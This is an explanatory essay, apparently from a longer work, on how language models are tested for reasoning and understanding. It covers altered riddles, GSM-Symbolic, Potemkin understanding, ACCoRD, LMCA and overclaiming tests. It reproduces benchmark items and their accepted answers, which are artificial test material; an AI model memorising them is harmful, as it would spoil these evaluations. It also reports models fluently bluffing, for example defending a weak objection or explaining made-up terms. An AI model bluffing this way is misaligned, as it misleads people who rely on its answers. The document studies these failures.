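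However, a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat the original answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of the riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Claude only 35%.

### The same puzzle in different words

A tester can check whether the familiar wording causes the errors by also asking the altered question in unfamiliar words. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with famous logic puzzles that they had made trivial.

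One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to become maroon, for example, the numbers of purple and yellow must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of three. The starting differences are two, two and four, so the answer is no.

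Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15. The purple and yellow chameleons can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. OpenAI's model o1 also answered yes, but its justification was that the original puzzle's argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, which doesn't prove that one is possible. So even a correct answer to an altered puzzle can come from a remembered method that doesn't justify it.

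On 97 such puzzles, o3's score fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the trivial versions, o1's from 86.7% to 59.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%. Four people checked the solutions for material from the original puzzles. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 22 repeated the original solution almost exactly, as did 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. This repetition is more direct evidence of recall than the count of inventive answers in *The Riddle Riddle*.

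For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version that kept the logic but changed the setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. All nine models they tested did better on these versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 66%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%.

But Gemini still got a third of these supposedly obvious questions wrong. If the new setting removed all effect of memory, memory caused only about a quarter of Gemini's errors on the trivial puzzles. The real share is probably higher, because a model may recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football. Some of the questions may also be less obvious than Malek and colleagues thought, and they report no human scores that would settle this.

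### Models that reason before answering

Fascendini and colleagues say that none of their nine models used extended reasoning (writing out a long chain of thought before answering), but they report turning it off only for Qwen3.5. Reasoning might help, because it gives a model more steps in which to detect that the cowboy leaves on a different day.

The cleanest test is to run the same model with reasoning on and off. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 80 altered puzzles. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did it with 100 new trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. (You have to drive, because the agency needs the car.) The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

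| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Altered puzzles | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Altered puzzles | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Altered puzzles | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Altered puzzles | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | New trick questions | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New trick questions | 77.3 | 80.3 |

Reasoning made three of the four models much worse at the altered puzzles. The models seem to have noticed the changes. An AI grader judged that Qwen3-32B had taken in the altered conditions in 96% of its attempts with reasoning, compared with 84% without. But as it reasoned further, it rejected them. One puzzle alters the famous Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that this must mean temporarily infertile, and worked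 out the usual Fibonacci numbers.

Jang and colleagues also altered competition mathematics problems, and tried cutting the reasoning short. When Qwen3-32B had to answer after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered problems from the AIME, an American school competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The long reasoning that the model needs for the original problems also leads it to solve them instead of the altered ones.

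The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a model that falls for one version will probably fall for several others, and the exact percentages are less certain than they look. The models are also from early 2025. The newer models Tang tested gained about three points from reasoning, but his questions are not edits of famous riddles, so memorized answers are less likely to mislead the models. His results therefore don't show that newer reasoning models have overcome the problem.

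Other studies compare different models. *PHANTOM RECALL*, by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), is a set of 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 54.4%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, got 59.7%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, got 29.5%. But o3 is also stronger than GPT-4o in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

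A more recent paper, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), includes an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. Across all the paper's altered problems, the models that didn't reason first did worst, which is the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found. Reasoning may help some models account for a change and lead others to disregard it, so a tester should report the results with and without it.

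The problem also occurs outside puzzles. *MedEinst* (2026) adds subtle evidence to medical cases that makes the most familiar diagnosis wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than weaker models on the ordinary cases, but it wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some of the weaker models.

### Changing names and numbers

A program can alter problems much faster than a person can. It needs a template, such as "[Name] buys [number] boxes of [number] eggs and breaks [number] of them", and a rule for calculating the answer. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper, used this method to build a benchmark with 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems. It reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

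The evidence for this well-known conclusion is weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Fifty versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 questions of this kind provide much less evidence than 5,000 unrelated ones. After accounting for this, they found a statistically significant change in the scores of only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic harder and explained the change for four of the eight.

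A drop in a model's average score may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. But it's hard to tell from the average why the model did worse, because it could be remembering the old solution or making a multiplication mistake. A tester who uses templates should therefore count how many wrong answers match the original problem's answer. Such matches were rare in MemoReason, the set of documents with invented details.

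Templates can vary the wording of simple problems as well as their numbers. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied such problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than other models, but their scores still varied a lot between versions.

GSM-Symbolic's most striking result came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%. For example, suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and five of the rolls are small. If the question is how many rolls the baker made, the answer is 70, and a model that subtracts the small rolls is wrong. But if the remark says that five rolls were burnt, and the question is how many rolls the baker has to sell, 65 is a sensible answer.

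A rerun in March 2026 used new remarks from an AI model and at first reproduced the large falls. A second AI model then reviewed 945 of the remarks and judged only 117 clearly irrelevant. With only those 117, neither GPT-4o nor Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than about two points. The filtering may also have removed the remarks that were hardest to ignore, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. Still, much of the original fall may have come from models treating remarks as relevant when they might well have been relevant.

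### Typos and second answers

Altered riddles have a similar problem. Someone who sees a famous riddle with one word changed may reasonably suspect a typo, and in ordinary conversation they would often be right. One puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4, because the ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is zero.

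But an ant that picks at random won't always pick clockwise, so the new sentence hardly makes sense. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4, as a careful student might. "All three ants walk clockwise" would have made the test fairer.

The writer can also tell the test-taker that the wording is deliberate. Jang and colleagues tried three such notes on their altered AIME problems. The best one raised Qwen3-32B's score with reasoning from 29.6% to 42.7%, close to its 43.4% without reasoning. On another set of altered mathematics problems, the best note raised the score from 30.6% to 40.5%, still below the 47.1% it got without reasoning. This suggests that suspicion about the wording causes much of the extra error that comes with reasoning, but it can't explain all the errors, since the model still got more than half of the problems wrong.

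Other altered questions have a second answer that the writer missed. In one riddle that Fascendini and colleagues used, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the only accepted explanation is that there are four people. But three people could also have one each, with one left over. Another altered question asks when Christmas ends. The accepted answer is 25 December, but someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas could defend a date in January.

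The cowboy riddle has this problem too, because a cowboy can leave on Monday and still have a horse called Friday. In the version Fascendini and colleagues used, he arrives on Sunday and stays one night, and they gave credit to anyone who said that the horse's name was Sunday and that he left on a Monday. That grading is fair, but it means graders can't use the question to detect the mistake that makes it a good example.

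A better version would ask for something that the old answer gets wrong. For example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three nights and rides out. On which day does he leave? The answer is Monday, and a test-taker who says "Friday" has probably remembered the riddle. ("Three nights" is better than "three days", because someone who counts Friday as the first day could answer Sunday.)

An altered riddle should also have an obvious answer. In a well-known riddle, a prisoner must choose between a room on fire, a room with an assassin and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safest choice because they must be dead. In the *PHANTOM RECALL* version, the lions haven't eaten for three days, and one model still said they would probably be dead. This is a bad mistake, but it isn't clear which room the model should have chosen. Fascendini and colleagues avoided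 this ambiguity by replacing the burning room with an empty one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded 43 of their more open-ended questions to narrow the possible answers. One is about a dog that crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. They now ask whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald, instead of asking how the dog crossed. The official answer is the bald dog. Having two options makes grading easier, but a guesser now has an even chance of choosing the frozen river, so that error is weaker evidence that a model answered from memory.

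Unclear questions can't explain most of the results in *The Riddle Riddle*. Claude Opus 4.6 got 35% of the altered riddles right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% and people got 80.5% with the same questions and the same list of accepted answers. Clearer questions would probably have raised Claude's score, but not by enough to match the other two.

Fascendini and colleagues also consider the defence that nearly every question that looks like a riddle has a trick, so it is rational for the models to look for one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. This is right for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, where reading the question is enough. But expecting a trick is a reasonable habit, and a model that has it may still be able to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

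### People match patterns too

One possible explanation for why a model falls for an altered riddle is that it only matches patterns, while people really reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people and models differ in this way in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. The set has 433 questions, some of which differ in only one word.

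For example, if soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? Nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct answer is "colder", but people and models often give the answer "warmer". The food also affects how people answer, although it shouldn't: 79% answered correctly when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

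People got 71% of the questions right on average, where guessing would get 50%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain their errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later showed them the questions they had got wrong. They tended to make the same mistakes and even to defend them. Models mostly did badly on the same types of question as people did. The model whose errors were most like people's, Gemma 4 12B, got only 61% right. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) did better than people, and their errors were less like people's.

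Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the similarity in the models' *attention heads*, small components that pass information from one word to another. Some heads affected the answer more when the topic changed, for example from a painting to a mountain, and others when the relation changed, for example from "north of" to "south of". A system that reasons abstractly about directions should depend mainly on the relation.

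When the researchers switched off the attention heads that respond to the topic, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads that respond to the relation had less effect than switching off random heads. They found the same overall pattern across 15 models and concluded that models resemble people because both match patterns.

The experiment supports this for the models, at least for the kind of question it tested. The evidence for people is indirect, because nobody switched off parts of a human brain, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Some of the human errors may also come from a sensible guess about what the writer meant, such as assuming that the question mentions Ali turning on the stove because the stew was going on it. People heat stew on a stove much more often than coffee, which would explain the huge difference between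 the two. A model makes the same kind of charitable reading when it corrects a supposed typo.

The altered riddles are still useful despite these results, because a model that says the cowboy's horse is called Friday has relied on something other than the facts in the question. But this mistake doesn't show that the model can't reason, since people who can reason also let familiar patterns override what they have read. People scored 80.5% on the altered riddles, but most of them probably didn't know the originals, so their score doesn't show that they resist such patterns better than models do. A fair comparison would require people who know the originals by heart.

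## Asking for a concept to be used, not defined

A test-taker can memorise a definition, just as they can memorise a famous riddle. Textbooks and glossaries define a well-known concept in much the same words, so a model will have read the definition many times. The question asking for it hardly varies either. People commit the sunk cost fallacy in countless ways, but "What is the sunk cost fallacy?" always has the same answer, which anyone can give after memorising one sentence.

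A test-taker could define the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it, even though you can't get the money back. To check whether they can use the idea, a question writer could describe a company that has spent £8 million on a bridge. Finishing it will cost another £4 million, the finished bridge will be worth £3 million, and half a bridge is worth nothing. The writer can build several tasks from these numbers.

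The simplest task is to classify the case by saying whether the company should finish the bridge or stop. If finishing costs £4 million, it should stop, because the bridge would be worth only £3 million. If finishing costs £1 million, it should go ahead, even though it will have spent £9 million in all on a bridge worth £3 million. Someone who remembers only that the sunk cost fallacy is about throwing good money after bad will probably say "stop" both times.

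The writer can also ask for an example. Without a constraint, the test-taker can repeat one from a textbook, such as the person who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. So the writer asks for three new amounts (already spent, cost to finish, value when finished) that make the project as a whole lose money but make finishing it the right decision. There are endless correct answers, and a program can check each one by testing whether the value is more than the cost to finish but less than the total cost.

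Another task is to repair a faulty example by changing one number. For example, a manager wants to pay £4 million to finish a bridge that will be worth £3 million, because otherwise the £8 million already spent will be wasted. Finishing would be the right decision if it cost less than £3 million, or if the bridge were worth more than £4 million. Someone who changes the £8 million hasn't understood that money already spent shouldn't affect the decision.

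Finally, the test-taker can judge an argument. Suppose again that finishing costs £1 million. A consultant says the company should stop, because nobody sensible pays £9 million for a bridge worth £3 million. This is a bad argument, because the £8 million is already spent whatever the company does. A test-taker who has memorised that sunk costs are a reason to stop will accept the argument.

The writer should put these tasks on separate sheets, because the version with the £1 million gives away an answer to the request for an example.

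### Why a short exam works for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) formally describe when a few questions are enough to test whether someone understands a concept. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each relevant piece of text that counts as a valid use of the concept under that interpretation, and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation people might have, including mistaken ones.

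The argument depends on this set being small and structured. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore rule out the likely misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of questions that does this. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

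The table applies this to four ways of understanding "haiku". It shows whether someone with each understanding would accept a three-line poem with the given syllable counts.

| What the test-taker thinks a haiku is | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 6-6-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | no |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | yes | no | yes |
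| Any three lines, if the first has 5 syllables | yes | yes | no |

Suppose people only ever have one of the first three interpretations. The poems 5-7-5 and 6-6-5 then form a keystone set, because only someone with the correct interpretation gets both right. A model with the fourth interpretation would also get both right but be wrong about 5-8-5. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside. Each case that such a model gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

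"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that keystone questions are a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h, the set that people might have. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The questions also work if models have only some of the human misunderstandings, or have new ones that the questions happen to catch. For example, the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems would together expose all three mistaken interpretations in the table. An exam written for people can therefore work for models too, but the examiner has to find out how models go wrong.

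### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for this problem using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked the models to define each concept and marked the answers themselves. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the full rhyme scheme and the metre. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

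The researchers then used these correct definitions as the keystone, and counted how often a model that had defined a concept failed to use it. They set three kinds of task:

- **Classify.** The model said whether something was an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
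- **Generate.** The model wrote an example under constraints. It might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Edit.** The model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku or adding a line to a Reddit post.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models. The published classification figures are twice as high, for a reason discussed below.

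| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| All answers | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing figure mostly reflects game theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rates, at 23% for generating and 29% for editing. Qwen2-VL's were 62% and 52%.

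The best-known example in the paper is about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a four-line poem about winter, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

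The question is well made because the answer depends on the term "ABAB". In an ABCB scheme, where the third line doesn't have to rhyme with anything, "soft" would be fine. GPT-4o could apparently identify the rule and recognize that the words didn't rhyme, but it failed to combine the two. "Soft" suits a cat and sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have picked it to fit the surrounding lines without checking whether its position required a rhyme.

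Mancoridis and colleagues say that this combination of answers is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That seems too strong, since a careless student might also write "soft" and see the mistake only when someone pointed it out. Still, the example shows that neither the definition nor the question about rhyme could reveal whether GPT-4o would apply the rule.

### Do models accept their own examples?

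A model that fails these tasks may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own texts in separate conversations and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, but 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. This conclusion fits GPT-4o, but not DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself and still got 52% of its edits wrong.

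The test may also have been too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online display of the questions and answers, includes texts that end with statements such as "this is a non-example of strict dominance", so a model can agree with itself just by reading the label. Yet GPT-4o got one such case wrong, a game it had repeatedly called a non-example of iterated dominance. It may have judged whether the passage was about iterated dominance, which it was, rather than whether the game was an example of it.

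Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a more general test, using questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade its answers, along with versions to which it had deliberately added a mistake. The grades were not what they should have been 31% of the time.

In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The researchers argue that such disagreements give a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also make a mistake and fail to notice it. But someone who understands cousins can lose count of the generations, so the figure is a lower bound on mistakes of any kind.

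### Testing the criticisms

The most common complaint about the study is that it doubles some of its error rates. Its overall "potemkin rate" for classification is 0.55, although the models got only about 28% of the questions wrong. The study doubles the rate because guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time. If a model can reliably answer 45% of the questions and guesses on the other 55%, it will get about 28% wrong, and doubling that gives the share it guessed. The correction is reasonable, but readers can easily mistake the result for the share of wrong answers.

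The correction also assumes that guesses are right 50% of the time. This holds for literature and game theory, where half the examples were genuine, but not necessarily for the Reddit posts. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled, so they should not be halved. The criticism changes one column of the results and leaves a large gap between defining concepts and using them.

A more serious problem is that the study's main claim is that models fail in ways people don't, but it gives no scores for people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of mistakes that, they say, people who understood the concepts wouldn't make, and they chose those examples to make this point. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either.

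The researchers partly concede this. They simulated a stricter keystone that required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. The share of cases in which a model got ten further questions right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call this a modest improvement, but even a test-taker who gets 91% of questions right would get ten in a row only about 39% of the time.

Some tasks also require more than the concept. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, which is hard for a system that reads text in tokens. To invent a game, it has to satisfy several numerical conditions at once, and one of these looks impossible. The instructions for symmetric games could require every number in the payoff table to be different, across both players. But in a symmetric game, both players get the same payoff whenever they choose the same strategy, so some numbers must repeat. The checking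 program may have applied the rule more loosely, but a human comparison group would probably have revealed the problem.

The grading raises doubts too. In one editing task, John and Alexa are going on a first date, and each can dress up or dress down. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets -3. Their other payoffs match, so changing either number to match the other makes the game symmetric. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, DeepSeek-V3 returned the original payoffs, which is wrong. Gemini 2.0 correctly gave both players 2 but was marked incorrect, while GPT-4o was marked correct for giving both players 3. Unless Gemini made a mistake later in its answer or used the wrong format, the grading is wrong.

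The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and results for newer ones are mixed. The models in the automata study got every definition right but failed many of the new design problems, though the difficulty of those problems may explain part of this. Claude Fable 5's near-perfect score on DTBench is some evidence against a gap, since many of the questions require applying a theory to a case. Neither test repeats the Potemkin tasks, so it isn't clear how large the gap is in current models. The 2025 study is good evidence that a correct definition can be misleading, but its error rates shouldn't be applied to models released since.

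A similar gap can appear in social understanding. Riemer (2025), in *Position*, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind (roughly, predicting what someone else will do) from "functional" theory of mind (roughly, acting sensibly on that prediction). Doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

### Consistency without an answer key

A program can check answers in game theory, but it can't check answers to many questions in ethics or the philosophy of mind. For those questions, an examiner can instead test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the three benchmarks in the index that Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026, is built on this idea.

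Let A be the claim that only living things can be conscious, and B the claim that no computer will ever write a great novel. A is true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B). If a model gives A a probability of 30% and, in a separate conversation, gives "A and B" a probability of 40%, its answers contradict each other, whatever the truth about consciousness. ACCoRD also tests whether a model's preferences are consistent.

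Models wrote almost 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. Cooper and colleagues approved 567 by hand and use only those in the index. This precaution is sensible because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for answering correctly.

A consistency test should also measure how large a contradiction is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities it examined were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest changes to become so. If an examiner marked each set right or wrong, almost every set would fail, and a model off by one percentage point would get the same mark as one off by fifty.

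Even perfect consistency doesn't prove comprehension. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables can write poems in that form, recognise them as haiku and reject correct ones, without ever contradicting themselves. A model that ignores the question and answers 50% to everything can also pass some consistency checks, since its P(A) is never less than its P(A and B), and its P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 100%. Another check would catch this, because P(A and B) and P(A and not-B) must add up to P(A), and here they add up to 100% instead of 50%. But no set of such checks can catch a coherent set of false beliefs.

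Some evidence suggests that consistency and accuracy are not closely related. A model is well *calibrated* if claims it considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that how often models behaved inconsistently in its tests was not strongly related to how well calibrated they were. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's answers, but finding none is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

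### Comparing a model's judgement with experts'

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) has an answer key of a kind. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is. Nobody can mark an answer to whether utilitarianism is true. But if Alice defends utilitarianism, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is reasonable, unless she has said that she is talking only about finite cases, which makes it almost irrelevant. Like the changed word in a minimal pair, her restriction changes the right verdict on the same objection.

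In LMCA, a model reads a position and an objection to it, then rates the objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the issue is, how strong the objection is and how good it is overall. The examiner compares these ratings with the experts' ratings.

One item gives an argument meant to refute the claim that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

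One plausible but mistaken objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone can accept it without thinking that Bertie has any duty. Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, with the explanation that the premise contains hidden moral content. Another objection in the dataset is that the second premise has moral content, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

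The two objections reach the same conclusion and use many of the same words, so a model has to work out which premise the moral conclusion depends on. Opus 4's explanation is a good example of a fluent bluff, since it would have sounded convincing in an essay.

To test how far the experts could be trusted, four to six of them independently rated 52 objections and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They settled all but three of their large disagreements, and mostly agreed on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed, but they may still have felt some pressure to conform. Most of the earlier disagreements were about what a text meant. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then show that they hadn't understood it, and the experts found it hard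 to decide how much credit to give.

By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections, and many have no other rating, so a model scores high largely by agreeing with one careful philosopher. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rates every objection 0.2 too high gets the same score as it would without the error, because correlation ignores such shifts. The experts' ratings are noisy, so the highest achievable score is estimated at about 85.

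A model could also raise its score by recognising an objection's writing style instead of judging its argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long objections they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while most of those written by models are weak. Comparing objections of similar length by the same author would be a better test.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench (20%). Cooper and colleagues put the ceilings of ACCoRD and DTBench at about 100, so with LMCA's ceiling at 85, the index's ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The top score, from August 2026, is Claude Opus 5's 73.6 ± 2.1. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD was about 68, against a ceiling of about 89. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in judging arguments and staying consistent,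 rather than in applying decision theories to cases. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

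## Questions about things that do not exist

When Claude Opus 4 explained why a bad objection was a good one, only a careful reader of the argument would have seen the mistake. A bluff is much easier to catch when the question is about something that doesn't exist. If an examiner makes up a term and asks what it means without defining it, anyone who confidently explains it is bluffing. The right response is to say that the term is unfamiliar or doesn't seem to exist.

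An examiner can also use real words to write a question that makes no sense, such as "How many kilograms of interest does this loan charge?" The right response is to reject the premise, because no number could answer the question. Unlike a solvable puzzle with a fact missing, it would still be unanswerable with more information.

### Real and fake terms on one list

Psychologists tried this on people long before language models existed. Ricciuti (1953), in *The Development of a Behavioral Measure*, noted that adults differ widely in how readily they admit ignorance when their pride is involved, and looked for a way to measure the difference. In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with a list of nonexistent items.

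Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, mixed the fakes with real items. Their questionnaire lists 150 people, events, ideas and products from ten subjects, and people rate their familiarity with each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In every group of 15 items, three are fakes, or *foils*. Paulhus and Harms (2004) reprint the physical science page in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*. It includes real items such as "Manhattan Project", "Plate tectonics" and "Photon", and the foils "Cholarine", "Ultralipid" and "Plates of parallax".

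The list needs real items as well as fake ones. If every item is fake, someone who answers "never heard of it" every time gets full marks, whether they are honest or lazy.

Suppose a list has 100 real terms and 100 fakes. Kate claims to know 80 of the real terms and 10 of the fakes, while Luke claims 95 and 60. Luke claims more real terms, but he seems to claim most things, so we can't tell how many of the 95 he knows.

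The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real terms that someone claims, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of fakes. The sensitivity measure *d′* ("d prime") combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Kate's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Luke's is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39.

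The formula assumes that every term feels familiar to some degree, and that familiarity follows two bell curves of equal width, one for the fakes and a higher one on the familiarity scale for the real terms. It also assumes that a person claims every term that feels more familiar than some threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. If Luke became as cautious as Kate and claimed only 10 fakes, his d′ of 1.39 implies that he would claim about 54 real terms, compared with her 80.

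The average of z(H) and z(F) measures *bias*, the general tendency to say yes. The table adds Joan, who is very cautious, and someone who declines everything.

| | Real terms claimed | Fakes claimed | Fakes declined | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 80 | 10 | 90 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Luke | 95 | 60 | 40 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Joan | 50 | 2 | 98 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −2.58 |

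(z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. The last row uses a common fix, which adds half a response to each count and one to each total.)

Joan claims far fewer real terms than Kate, yet she separates real from fake almost as well. The person who declines everything does best on the fakes but can't tell the two kinds of term apart at all. A tester who doesn't want to assume bell curves can instead subtract the percentage of fake terms claimed from the percentage of real terms claimed, which gives Kate 70, Luke 35 and Joan 48. This also exposes the person who always declines, who scores 0, but it penalises Joan heavily for her caution. Paulhus and Harms tried both methods on students, and the choice of method made little difference to the results.

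In the 2003 study, students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the fakes. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5, partly because a rating as low as 1 out of 6 counted as a claim. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, 64% of 168 people claimed some knowledge of a non-existent mathematical concept at least once, although few rated their knowledge as high as the middle of the scale.

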